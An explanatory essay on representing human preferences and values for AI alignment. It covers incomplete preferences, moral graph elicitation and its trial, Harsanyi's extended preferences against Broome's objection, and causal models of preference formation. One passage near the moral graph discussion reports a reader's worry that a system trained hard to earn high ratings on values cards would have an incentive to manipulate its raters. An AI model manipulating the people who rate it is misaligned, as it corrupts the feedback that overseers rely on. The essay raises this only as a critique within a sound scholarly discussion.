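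*The small improvement argument* (2008) replies that such examples may only show that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. This probably makes little difference to a system helping Ana, since either way it shouldn't claim to know which career is better. It matters more whether she simply lacks information, because the system could then find it for her.

### A set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent Ana's attitudes. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher number.

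| Career | Function that stresses security | Function that stresses freedom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Better-paid law | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.85 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

Both functions score the better-paid law job above the original one, but they rank philosophy differently. Each career now has a list of numbers, or vector, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz mentions as a possible way to represent incommensurable items. Averaging each list would bring the problem back, because philosophy would then score the same as the original law job and lower than the better-paid one.

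The set rules out the original law job if the better-paid one is available, but it leaves open the choice between the better-paid job and philosophy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help Ana make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer.

Some decision theorists argue that gaps like this are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Ana might swap the better-paid law job for philosophy, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap philosophy for the original, lower-paid law job. She would end up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. A system that follows this rule has to remember her earlier choices as well as her preferences.

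Incomplete preferences seem to be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

Sets make it harder to compare people. If Ana's set has two functions and Ben's has three, each option has six possible totals, even with a common unit. As with the rough comparisons that Sen allowed, one option clearly has the larger total only if its total is larger for all six pairs of functions.

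### The reasons behind a preference

Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer the train to the plane, Ana because she hates airports and Ben because he wants to pollute less. Their rankings are the same, but if an airline introduces a low-emission plane, Ben might switch and Ana probably won't. A model that stores their reasons could predict this difference.

A list of weights could also predict it if someone had included pollution as a feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many values are too complex to treat as simple features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a system has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to doing it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then chooses. The method is an untested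 proposal, and they accept that a single score can be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

### From an interview to a card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces moral graph elicitation, a way to collect people's reasons and combine them. It defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. For example, when you choose a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value it being intimate enough for a real conversation.

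The first half of the process produces a card for each participant's value:

1. The participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT and says what it should consider in its answer. In the trial, the questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.
2. An interviewer, played by the language model GPT-4, asks what the participant paid attention to in similar choices of their own. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a personal story or about someone they admire.
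3. The interviewer leaves out criteria that are only means to an end and writes a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
4. If an earlier card seems to express the same value, the system shows the participant that card instead.

The lists are meant to be more precise than words like "honesty". One person might use that word to mean paying attention to the limits of their evidence, while another might mean noticing how a listener could misunderstand them.

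### Which value is wiser?

The second half of the process connects the cards. On this approach, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters.

GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In the homework example, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the underlying aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better way to reach it. Each participant reads three such stories and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context.

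The graph can leave some pairs of values unranked. Participants considered curiosity wiser than discipline for motivating a child, but they considered neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

Klingefjord and colleagues pick the winning values for each context with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a card with a high score, so support can build up along a chain of arrows. But PageRank also ranks cards against each other when nobody has compared them. If a context contained only these three cards and the one arrow from discipline to curiosity, PageRank with its usual settings would give curiosity about 0.48 and each of the others 0.26. Curiosity would therefore outrank a healthy family environment, although nobody had judged it wiser.

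### What the trial found

The trial involved 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues judged it by six criteria that they think any target for training AI should meet.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
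|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It is clear which value applies when, and what it recommends | Arrows have contexts, and cards list what to pay attention to |
| Generalisable | Values carry over to new situations | Participants endorsed cards from other questions as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%) |
| Scalable | Values become wiser as more people take part | A card associated with relevant experience rose in the ranking |
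| Robust | Outsiders can't easily influence the result | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as others |
| Legitimate | The people affected endorse the process | Survey answers |
| Auditable | People can inspect the result and see where it came from | Anyone can trace a winning card back to participants' answers |

Some of this evidence is weak. The system chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own value, which may explain why cards from other questions did equally well. The card that rose in the ranking, "Informed Autonomy", was the most common one among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, but it came up in only 22% of their 60 conversations.

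In the survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and about three quarters said they had gained respect for the others. The process scored higher on every legitimacy question than two comparison studies of 300 people each, in which participants voted on one another's short comments.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report an 89% figure for fairness from the trial, but they describe the question in two ways. In one description, participants saw their own card between a less wise and a wiser neighbour and said whether its position was fair. In the other, people whose card had lost said whether they endorsed the winner ahead of their own. Answers to the second question would be much stronger evidence. Under either description, participants did not judge the whole graph or the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it.

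### One appointment for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben both want a counsellor's last free appointment this week. The graph might contain an arrow from a card about serving whoever asked first to a card about noticing who would suffer most from waiting. A booking system could use this to determine what to look for, but it would still have to estimate whether Ana or Ben would suffer more. The graph couldn't help with that, because participants compared values and never compared one person's gain with another's.

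The graph has no utilities to add up, and the size of the majority behind an arrow, like any vote count, doesn't measure how much anyone has at stake.

This is less of a problem for a policy on how a chatbot should advise parents, because giving one parent good advice doesn't leave less for another. The graph can guide the policy by showing which considerations people find wiser. Some people may still be worse off, such as a parent whose child does need discipline, and the graph doesn't record how much they lose.

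Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit conflicts where one side's gain is the other's loss. They expect these conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest giving people separate personalised models or holding a vote. Neither would resolve Ana and Ben's conflict over a single appointment, because personalised models can't create a second appointment and a vote between the two would tie.

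### Who words the cards?

GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, decided which to merge and wrote the stories, so its biases could affect every stage. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could be biased. The main protection for the cards is that participants could correct them. In addition, 95% of participants felt that the merged version of their card represented them well.

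One published conversation shows how this protection can fail. A participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant objected that it should apply only to Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate the participant's own faith. The interviewer replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, then accepted it without adding the restriction. But the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone shares. The winning card in that part of the graph was about each user's personal relationship with their faith, and this participant might well have rejected it.

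### Are the arrows just majority opinion?

An arrow shows that most respondents agreed with a story, and majorities can be wrong about what is wise. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their question is better than an ordinary vote because participants see the reasoning behind a change of values and judge whether someone has learned from it. They admit they can't guarantee that people use "wiser" in the intended sense.

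Each story is also written to make a particular change look like progress. Researchers could test how much this matters by writing an equally persuasive story about the reverse change, from curiosity to discipline. If most people also agreed that this change was progress, the arrow would mainly reflect how the stories were written.

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph and ignored its arrows. This suggests that the judgements were fairly consistent, but they could still share a bias.

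### Richer models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument about preferences to ordinary text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. They argue that AI systems need "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support one another. Such a model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or accept a new value only if it corrects a mistake in an old one.

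Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The moral graph is one of their main examples, but this isn't an independent endorsement, because all three of the graph's creators contributed to the paper.

Values cards are also still text that a language model has to interpret. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that applying written principles to a particular case requires weighing values against one another, which supposedly can't be done if they are incommensurable. Contexts narrow the problem, but the model still has to decide which context applies and what the card means there. For example, the "Igniting Curiosity" card has ChatGPT look for moments when the user's eyes light up, which it can't see in a typed conversation.

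Li adds that methods based on public participation depend on people having the means to take part, so they could make existing inequalities worse.

Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that values in this format would be safer for an AI system to pursue than preferences or goals, because they are closer to what people care about. A reader commenting on the announcement post, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, objected that a system trained hard to produce text that people rate highly on these values would still have an incentive to manipulate those people. The reader thought the safety came from asking an ordinary language model to follow the cards, without optimising strongly for them. The trial couldn't settle this because it built the graph but left training a model on it for later.

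## A preference function shared by everyone: Harsanyi's proposal and Broome's objection

The moral graph couldn't show whether Ana or Ben would suffer more from waiting for the counsellor. The economist John Harsanyi thought we could answer such questions from preferences themselves. He argued that people want different things only because different causes, such as genes and upbringing, have shaped them. A function that included all those causes would be the same for everyone, so it seemed to offer a single scale for comparing Ana's life with Ben's.

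The idea suits machine learning, because a network can easily take a person's background as an input. But Broome (1993) showed in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that the argument confuses what people want with what makes them want it.

### Preferring to be someone else

An ordinary preference is between circumstances, such as Ben's preference for the mountains over the coast. An extended preference is between living one life as one person and living another life as another person. Carla might prefer being Ana in the mountains, with Ana's tastes, to being Ben at the coast, with Ben's tastes. In symbols, she prefers (a, χᵢ) to (b, χⱼ), where a and b are conditions of life and χᵢ and χⱼ are the characteristics of two people.

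Ana's ordinary ranking contains only her own situations, and Ben's contains only his. Carla's extended ranking contains both, so it can be used to compare Ana's level of wellbeing with Ben's. If she can also rank gambles over whom to be, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method turns her ranking into utilities with a common unit. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that the idea attracts people who think wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, because they would otherwise have a separate ranking for each person and nothing to connect them.

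Carla can't choose to become Ana, but people often have preferences about things they can't bring about. Someone with an incurable illness would still prefer to be well.

### An observer who might be anyone

Harsanyi used extended preferences to argue that society should maximise average utility. In the reconstruction by Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, an observer chooses between social states without knowing who they will be. They have the same chance of being each of the n people, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer's choices between gambles are consistent, they rank each state x by

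W(x) = (1/n) × (u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)),

where uⱼ(x) is the utility of being person j in that state.

Mongin shows that this gives one answer for society only if all observers have the same extended preferences. Suppose Ana, as observer, gives a score of 1 to being herself at the coast, 0.6 to being Ben in the mountains, and 0 to being either of them in the other place. The coast then averages 0.5 and the mountains 0.3. Ben, as observer, gives the same scores except for a 1.2 to being himself in the mountains, so the mountains average 0.6 and rank above the coast.

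Both observers respect what Ana and Ben want for themselves and give them equal chances. The observers disagree because Ben's numbers are twice as large in one observer's ranking as in the other's. Extended preferences were supposed to solve this problem, so Harsanyi needed a reason to think that everyone's extended preferences are the same.

### The causal argument

He gave his reason most fully in 1977. Broome reconstructs it roughly as follows:

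1. Differences in preference have causes. If Ana likes comfort and Ben likes excitement, something about their genes, upbringing or circumstances explains why.
2. Put all the causes, φ, into the utility function, which becomes u(x; φ). Anyone subject to the same causes has the same preferences, so the function no longer needs a label for each person.
3. Do the same for extended preferences, and describe each life so fully that (x, χ) includes everything people care about and everything that influences their preferences. The function is now U(x, χ; φ).
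4. The form of this function depends on the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone, and scientists could in principle discover it.
5. Since the function is the same for everyone and represents extended preferences, it represents extended preferences that everyone shares. It can therefore show whether the mountains would be better for Ana than the coast would be for Ben.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made a similar argument in the early 1970s, in a book later translated as *Justice and Equity* (Kolm, 1997). He proposed treating whatever causes two people's preferences to differ as one of the things they have preferences about. Once all these causes are included, everyone supposedly has the same "fundamental preferences". Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1977 that a person's goods should include the ability to enjoy wine as well as the wine. He thought that if the list of goods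 were complete in this way, everyone should have the same utility function.

Broome doesn't dispute that a full account of the causes would give the same function for everyone, but he objects that this function doesn't represent preferences everyone shares.

### Age, comfort and excitement

His example is a person whose preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on their age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

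The weight on comfort grows as the person gets older. If they have more comfort than excitement, U also rises with age, which might suggest that they like getting older. But dividing U by t/100 gives

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, this divides the utility of every option by the same positive number, so the ranking of the options stays the same. V therefore represents the same preferences and the same effect of age on them. Yet V falls with age whenever e is greater than 1.

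Suppose a quiet holiday has 20 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and a lively one has 10 of comfort and 20 of excitement. With natural logarithms, the two functions give these utilities:

| Age | U, quiet | U, lively | V, quiet | V, lively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.48 | 2.82 | 9.90 | 11.29 |
| 75 | 2.82 | 2.48 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

Both functions correctly predict that the person will choose the lively holiday at 25 and the quiet one at 75. But as the person ages, U for the quiet holiday rises from 2.48 to 2.82, while V falls from 9.90 to 3.76. Neither change shows whether the person likes being older, because neither function contains any preferences about age.

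The same thing happens if the two rows describe different people. If Ben is 25, Ana is 75 and both take the quiet holiday, U is higher for Ana and V is higher for Ben, so the functions can't show which of them is better off.

### One function, many orderings

Broome states a general rule. If U(x; φ) represents preferences over objects x that result from causes φ, another function V represents the same preferences and the same effect of the causes if and only if

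V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ),

where f increases with its first argument. In the example, f(U, t) = 100U/t. Because f can also depend on φ, we can rescale the utilities differently for each set of causes. A change in the causes that raises U can therefore lower V.

The semicolon separates the objects of people's preferences from what shapes those preferences. For each value of φ, the function contains one ordering of the objects, but nothing in it compares a place in one ordering with a place in another. It is like a book with one person's ranking on each page. Sharing the book doesn't give people the same ranking, or show how third place on Ana's page compares with third place on Ben's.

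The function has no common level or unit (see the table in the first section), and labeling the rankings by cause instead of by name doesn't provide either.

### When people want the things that shape them

The mistake is obvious when the cause is age, but harder to notice when the cause is also something people want, such as education. Education changes people's preferences, and many people want more of it. Broome accepts that one thing can be both a cause and an object of preference, but these are still two different roles.

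In another of his examples, comfort is addictive, so the weight on comfort is h/100, where h is the amount of comfort the person already has. With 60 units, they prefer 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. With 40 units, they have the opposite preference. Setting h equal to the comfort in each combination can't measure how well off anyone is overall, because U and V represent the same preferences but rank the combinations differently. Under U, both score 3.93. Under V, the first scores 6.55 and the second 9.83.

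Harsanyi appears to make the same substitution. He counts education, for example, both as part of a life someone is thinking about and as a cause of their preferences. These are different variables, because Carla's preferences were shaped by the education she had, not the one she would have had as Ana.

Broome found a similar error in a 1978 model of addiction by Menahem Yaari. In a simple version, a person's utility today is w₁w₂ + b, where w₁ is yesterday's whisky, w₂ is today's whisky and b is today's bread. With w₂ = 3 and b = 12, doubling yesterday's whisky from 2 to 4 raises utility from 18 to 24. Yaari assumed that such a rise is good for the person if nothing else changes. But the function w₂ + b/w₁ represents the same preferences today, and it falls from 9 to 6. Yesterday's drinking has made the person want whisky more, but that doesn't mean it was good for them. Yaari avoided the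 mistake in a later paper.

Kolm's procedure fails for a similar reason. Thinking about what causes a preference doesn't free anyone from that cause's influence. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He knows that as a financial adviser he wouldn't care so much about knowledge, but he does care about it now. An adviser could have the opposite preference for the same kind of reason. Mongin adds the case of a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker who would each like to be the other. Both may understand the two lives perfectly and still disagree about which is better.

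### A network that takes a person's background as input

Broome's argument also applies to machine learning, though he wasn't writing about it. Suppose a company trains one network on many people's choices. The network takes an option and a description of a person's background, and outputs a utility. Sharing the network doesn't guarantee that the outputs for Ana and Ben are on the same scale. Inferring that it does repeats the error in the causal argument.

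Age could be the only background input, for example, with Ana and Ben having to share one of the two holidays. Any of these outputs would predict their choices equally well:

| Output of the network | Ana's gain from the quiet holiday | Ben's gain from the lively one | Holiday with the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.35 | 0.35 | Tie |
| U divided by t/100 | 0.46 | 1.39 | Lively |
| U divided by 1 − t/100 | 1.39 | 0.46 | Quiet |

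If people always pick what they prefer, we can't tell from their choices which output is right, so details of the training will determine which one the network learns. The learned profiles described earlier have the same structure, with a profile in place of the background, and the size of their rewards did vary greatly between profiles.

When choices are less consistent, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with a particular multiplier for each background, but as with the profiles, that multiplier partly reflects how consistently people choose. The network could also add to its outputs any amount that depends only on age without changing any predicted choice, so the outputs still wouldn't show who is better off.

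Hammond (2013) makes the corresponding point about Harsanyi's observer in *Extending the Original Position*. Preferences with a person's identity held fixed leave a separate multiplier undetermined for each type of person. A planner can even choose these multipliers so that one person's preferences decide every choice among a fixed set of outcomes.

The background input might still help the network predict what a new user will choose, or how Ben's preferences would differ if he were 75. To compare Ana with Ben, though, the designer has to add a common unit, perhaps based on a shared good or on people's judgements about who has more at stake. The comparison then depends on that extra information, and the designer should be able to explain why it is appropriate.

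### Measuring happiness instead

Kolm replied to Broome in 1994. The reply's opening sentence, as corrected the next year (Kolm (1995), *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"*), describes fundamental preferences as "interpersonally comparable, ordinal and eudemonistic", where "eudemonistic" means that they concern happiness.

Kolm writes in the foreword to his translated book that a level of utility can stand for a real experience, such as satisfaction or suffering. We can often tell that one person is suffering more than another without knowing how much more. He therefore accepts comparing levels of utility between people but rejects any general measure of the differences between those levels, and with it classical utilitarianism. His own principle is to help the most miserable people first, which only requires finding them, and he says that is "all too easy".

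This avoids the rescaling problem. If the numbers stand for how happy people are, dividing Ana's and Ben's by different amounts could misrepresent who is happier. But the comparison now comes from happiness rather than preferences. This is compatible with Broome, who is sure that we can compare people's wellbeing but thinks the basis must be something other than preferences.

Mongin suggests a similar way to rescue part of Harsanyi's argument. If the universal function measures something like satisfaction directly, without having to represent anyone's preferences, it could be the same for every observer. But this doesn't show that society should give everyone's utility equal weight. Mongin thinks people who accept such an objective measure should argue for their ethics directly, without going through the impartial observer.

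Hammond tries to settle the dispute by separating two claims. The first, which Broome had already accepted, is that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference. Hammond sketches a model of this in which a person's "type" both determines their utility function and is one of the things they have preferences about. The second claim is that everyone then has the same fundamental preferences, and Hammond finds no formal justification for it.

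His own proposal is to ask people to choose between gambles that give them different chances of becoming each person. For example, Carla might choose between a 50% chance of being Ana in the mountains and a 60% chance of being Ben there, with the other possible outcome of each gamble also specified. A full set of such choices would give her utilities a common unit and, with non-existence set at zero, a common level. But someone else could make different comparisons from Carla's.

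### Would anything of Carla be left?

Another argument for shared extended preferences doesn't depend on causes. Broome finds it mixed in with the causal argument in Harsanyi's work, and thinks Arrow uses it too.

If becoming Ana means taking on every feature of her personality, nothing of Carla would remain. Living as Ana would therefore be exactly as good for Carla, or for anyone else, as it is for Ana. So if it would be better for Carla to be Ana in the mountains than Ben at the coast, it would be better for everyone. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all share this preference.

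Broome accepts all of Harsanyi's argument except the assumption that people prefer whatever would be better for them. One could defend this assumption by saying that a life is better for someone because they prefer it. But then Carla's preference would make it true that Ana is better off in the mountains than Ben is at the coast, and it is hard to see how Carla's preference could do that.

The other defence is that wellbeing is independent of preferences, but people usually prefer what is good for them. Since people make mistakes, this could show at most that rational and well-informed people must agree, a limit that Arrow and Harsanyi both accept. Broome doubts that even these people must agree, because he and the financial adviser have different values and neither seems irrational or ignorant. He suspects that people who expect agreement are assuming that a good life consists of a single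 thing, such as happiness, so that any two lives can be compared by how much of it they contain.

Broome (1998) later went further in *Extended preferences*, where he argues against ordinalism, the view that information about wellbeing can come only from preferences. Because ordinalism does rule out comparing people's wellbeing, he thinks we should reject it.

### Preferences or judgements?

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has defended a different account in works including *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014). Carla knows she can't be Ana, so it is unclear what preferring to be Ana could mean. According to Greaves and Lederman, Adler therefore treats Carla's supposed preference as a judgement that Ana in the mountains is better off than Ben at the coast.

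Greaves and Lederman object that this no longer bases the comparison on preferences, because a judgement about who is better off isn't a preference. They also think it is unnecessary. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper notices that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, but doesn't realise that he is the one doing it. Believing "I am making a mess" is different from believing that a particular person is making a mess. Similarly, Carla can prefer being Ana without wanting the impossible situation in which Carla and Ana are the same person.

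Whether these attitudes count as preferences may not matter much to a designer, though. A system could ask people who is better off and record their answers. Its comparisons would then have an explicit source that people could examine and dispute.

*Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) uses a function w(a, R) to assign a wellbeing number to a combination of a person's attributes a, such as health or income, and their preferences R. The numbers are meant to be comparable between people. But if w only had to rank attributes as each person does, Broome's rule would allow a separate rescaling for every R. Whoever constructs w therefore has to add a further principle that connects the scales.

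### What happens when people disagree

Without shared extended preferences, a planner has to combine Ana's with Ben's. Greaves and Lederman show that this can produce a contradiction. The following rankings fit their example:

| Place | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being Ben by the sea | Being Ana by the sea |
| 2 | Being Ana in the city | Being Ben in the city |
| 3 | Being Ana by the sea | Being Ben by the sea |
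| 4 | Being Ben in the city | Being Ana in the city |

Ana and Ben each prefer the city to the sea for themselves. If wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, each is better off in the city. Both also think it is better to be Ana by the sea than Ben in the city, and better to be Ben by the sea than Ana in the city. If we accept the comparisons on which they agree, the result is a cycle: Ana in the city is better off than Ana by the sea, who is better off than Ben in the city, who is better off than Ben by the sea, who is better off than Ana in the city.

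The cycle could not arise if everyone had to rank lives as Ana the way Ana does, and lives as Ben the way Ben does. Harsanyi assumed this and called it the principle of acceptance. But Greaves and Lederman argue that rational people can violate it. For example, someone who thinks little of bankers' values might prefer having those values and living as an academic to having them and living as a banker.

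One response is to require that the preferences of informed, rational people never contradict the facts about who is better off. This restores the principle of acceptance, but it also means that whenever two rational people have opposite preferences between two lives, neither life can be better than the other, nor can they be equally good. In a large country, someone will disagree about almost any pair. For example, if even one rational person thinks education is harmful, an educated life can't count as better than an otherwise identical life with less education.

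A stricter response requires informed, rational preferences to match those facts exactly. Everyone then agrees by definition, but the account becomes circular. On this account, one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they are rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about arithmetic.

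They conclude that extended preferences aren't a promising basis for comparing wellbeing. They suggest two alternatives for people who still want to base wellbeing on preferences. One is to compare positions within each person's ranking, which resembles the rescaling rules discussed earlier. The other is to treat strength of desire as a basic fact, comparable between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants ice cream more than another does. They think this second idea needs much more work.

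### Making only some comparisons

Comparing every pair of lives may be unnecessary. Broome is sure that some lives are better than others but doubts that every pair has a ranking. A rough common unit of the kind Sen allowed can still settle lopsided conflicts, such as the one between Nero's gain from burning Rome and the other Romans' losses.

Since 2010, Marcus Pivato has developed models of social choice that need only approximate comparisons of this kind. In one, a ranking covers combinations of circumstances and psychological traits but leaves some pairs unranked. In another, a complete ranking exists but the planner is unsure what it is.

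Even an approximate comparison between Ana and Ben needs evidence beyond what they choose and why. Broome's rule allows any positive multiplier for each set of causes, so any limits on the multiplier have to come from other evidence, such as how much pain each of them would feel or what people who know them both think is at stake.

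## Models of where preferences come from

A causal model of preferences can explain how a preference arose and predict what would change it. It can also predict what someone would want after an intervention, such as a course of therapy or the end of an advertising campaign. But knowing what causes Ana's and Ben's preferences doesn't put their utilities on a common scale, as Broome showed.

### Two people who prefer tea

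Ana and Ben both prefer tea to coffee. Ana has drunk tea every morning since childhood. Ben switched from coffee last month after seeing an advertisement that presented tea as calming. A preference record has the same entry for both, which is enough for a café to get today's orders right.

If the advertising stops, the record of their choices still predicts tea for both. A causal model might predict that Ben will go back to coffee and Ana won't. It could be wrong about Ben, because a month of drinking tea may have made it a habit. To find out, researchers could stop showing the advertisement to a random half of the people like Ben and compare what the two halves drink. No amount of data on Ben's orders during the campaign would show whether he'd keep drinking tea after it ends.

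The cause of a preference also affects whether a system should act on it. If the advertisement falsely claimed that tea cures migraines, a system that buys Ben's groceries should probably tell him the claim is false before buying tea. If the advertisement only made him notice that tea calms him, his preference seems no worse than Ana's, which she may never have thought about. The causal model provides facts for this judgement, but somebody still has to decide which causes discredit a preference.

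It also can't determine who should get the last tea bag. Ben's preference is newer and may not last, but he could still want tea more than Ana does this morning.

### Preferences from properties

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a formal model of changes like Ben's. Every option has properties, but only some of them affect a person's preferences at a given time. Dietrich and List call these the motivationally salient ones. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same throughout. If M is the set of salient properties, the person likes x at least as much as y exactly when

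{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high in the weighing relation".

In their example, someone chooses between four cakes, and the weighing relation puts sweet and healthy first, then healthy, then sweet, then neither.

| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
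| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first place |
| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first place |
| None | All four tie |

One weighing relation produces all four rankings. Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy two axioms. The person must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties, and a newly salient property that neither option has must not change the preference between them. (The proof assumes that if two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they have in common can also be salient on their own.)

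Suppose Ben ranks calm above strength, and strength above having neither. Before the advertising campaign, only strength was salient to him, so he chose coffee. The campaign made calm salient too, so he chose tea. If calm stops being salient when the campaign ends, he will return to coffee.

Ben's preference may have changed without his learning anything, since he may have known all along that tea is calming. Dietrich and List argue that we can't in general treat such changes as responses to new information. People switch back and forth between preferences, but they don't usually unlearn facts. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may also stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him inside, even though he would learn nothing new about wine.

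A model this flexible could explain almost any choice after the fact, but Dietrich and List argue that it makes definite predictions once we add hypotheses about which properties can be salient together, which situations make them salient, and how the person ranks combinations. One hypothesis can be enough for a test. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, nobody can sort options into more than 2³ = 8 levels. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain what makes a property salient, and a system would need that explanation to predict what Ben will do when the advertising stops.

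The weighing relation only ranks combinations of properties, so it provides no common unit for comparing people. In one application, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and the weighing relation adds up the payoffs that are salient to each player. A player defects if moved only by their own payoff and cooperates if also moved by the other player's. The two players can be compared only because Dietrich and List assume that a unit of money counts the same whoever receives it.

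### Wanting something as a means

A causal model of the world is easy to confuse with a causal model of preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses the first kind to work out what people want as a means to something else. Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu and believes that the vaccine makes it less likely. The value of an outcome o to her is

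V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all the outcomes x that o affects,

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. The impact is the expected value of what happens to x if o occurs, minus its expected value if o doesn't occur. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact is then −1 − (−3) = 2. If she thought the vaccine did nothing, the impact would be 0.

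Deriving preferences from a person's beliefs and values would let a system predict preferences that the person has never shown. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of a French president, for example, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he objects that a utility function leaves out such reasons. The approach is still a proposal, and a system using it would have to learn people's beliefs as well as their values.

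This model contains the causal links Miriam believes in, such as that the vaccine prevents flu. These links explain why she wants the vaccine and predict that she would lose interest if she stopped believing it worked, but they don't explain why she minds having flu. Similarly, the model could derive Ben's preference for tea from his wish to feel calm, and then predict what he would think of a new herbal drink. It couldn't predict that the wish will fade when the advertising stops.

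### Values as inputs to decisions

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, wants to find what lies behind all of a person's preferences. He proposes that some process in the brain takes values as inputs and generates decisions. He treats preferences as regularities that we observe in the resulting actions, rather than as causes of decisions, which is how we usually think of them. He allows one exception, that people can notice their own preferences and take them into account.

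There is some evidence that decisions can come before preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less. This happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, so it doesn't support the view that preferences always come from decisions.

Worley's "best guess" is that the inputs to preferences are valence, meaning how good or bad something feels. He suggests modelling valence as the minimisation of prediction error, the gap between what the brain expects and what it senses. Learning someone's values would then be a problem for neuroscience. He hopes this would reveal preferences that people have had no occasion to show in their behaviour.

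On this view, Ana's morning tea might feel good partly because her brain expects it. It is harder to explain why anyone would try something new, since a person who only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark, quiet room. One possible answer is that the brain also expects food and company, which the room lacks. But those built-in expectations would then explain most of our preferences, and we would still have to discover what they are. Worley accepts that many poorly understood systems lie between neurons and anything we would call a value.

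One reader objected that modelling what generates a thing isn't necessarily easier than modelling the thing itself, since humans are much easier to model than evolution. Worley agreed that his route is harder, but he expects methods based on behaviour to fail. Another reader found it plausible that the brain uses valence as a single currency for rating most decisions and predictions, but denied that this makes valence the same as human values. This reader argued that an AI system should learn what people care about, which we describe in terms of preferences and tastes. The second objection seems stronger, because even a complete account of the brain wouldn't show which of its signals a system should serve.

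### Would a shared brain signal give a common unit?

De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies as evidence that people's motivation is best explained by calculations in a "basic currency of subjective value". This evidence is about how one mind compares its own options, so it doesn't show that we could compare Ana's gain with Ben's by reading the amounts. Similarly, people in France and Japan all compare goods by price, but we can't work out from this how many yen make a euro.

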